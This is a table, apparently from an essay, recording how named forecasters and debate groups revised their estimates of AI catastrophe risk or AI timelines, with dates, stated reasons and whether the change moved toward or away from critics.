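| Ben Garfinkel | Down about tenfold | By about 2019 | The classic arguments no longer convinced him | Toward the critics, as one of them |
| Holden Karnofsky | More concerned; no comparable numbers | 2012 to 2016 | Weak counterarguments, progress in AI, trust in the people who were worried | Away from the critics, mostly ones outside the movement, with some capability news |
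| Toby Ord | Same published figure | 2020 to 2024 | Developments pointed both ways, and he had rounded | No movement, though he may not have recalculated |
| Joe Carlsmith | 5% to over 10% | May 2022, before ChatGPT | His number implied too little fear of advanced AI | None of the four: he corrected an inconsistency, probably with help from more worried critics |
| Open Philanthropy's judges | No large change reported | 2023 | Entries did not move their views "a ton" | No movement, or too little to report |
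| Worried debaters | Median 25% to 20% | April and May 2023, after GPT-4 | Mostly the response of governments and the public | None of the four: political news |
| Sceptical debaters | Median 0.10% to 0.12% | April and May 2023 | Varied | No movement |
| Commenter joining the AI Safety Institute | About 30% to about 25% | 2023, after GPT-4 | Governments took AI seriously | None of the four: political news that followed a new model |
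| Robins | About 3% to 17.42% | 2025 to 2026 | Dropped most of an earlier discount | None of the four: a change of method, with some capability news |
| Ajeya Cotra, timelines only | Median from about 2050 to about 2040 | 2020 to 2022 | A lower bar for transformative AI, cheaper training, a corrected error | None of the four: new arguments, mostly from people who expected AI sooner |
| Ajeya Cotra, software forecast only | 24 hours to over 100 hours | January to March 2026 | Results from Opus 4.6 | Tracking capability news |
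| Rob Wiblin, timelines only | About a year shorter | January to July 2026 | Useful agents, revenue, faster research | Tracking capability news |
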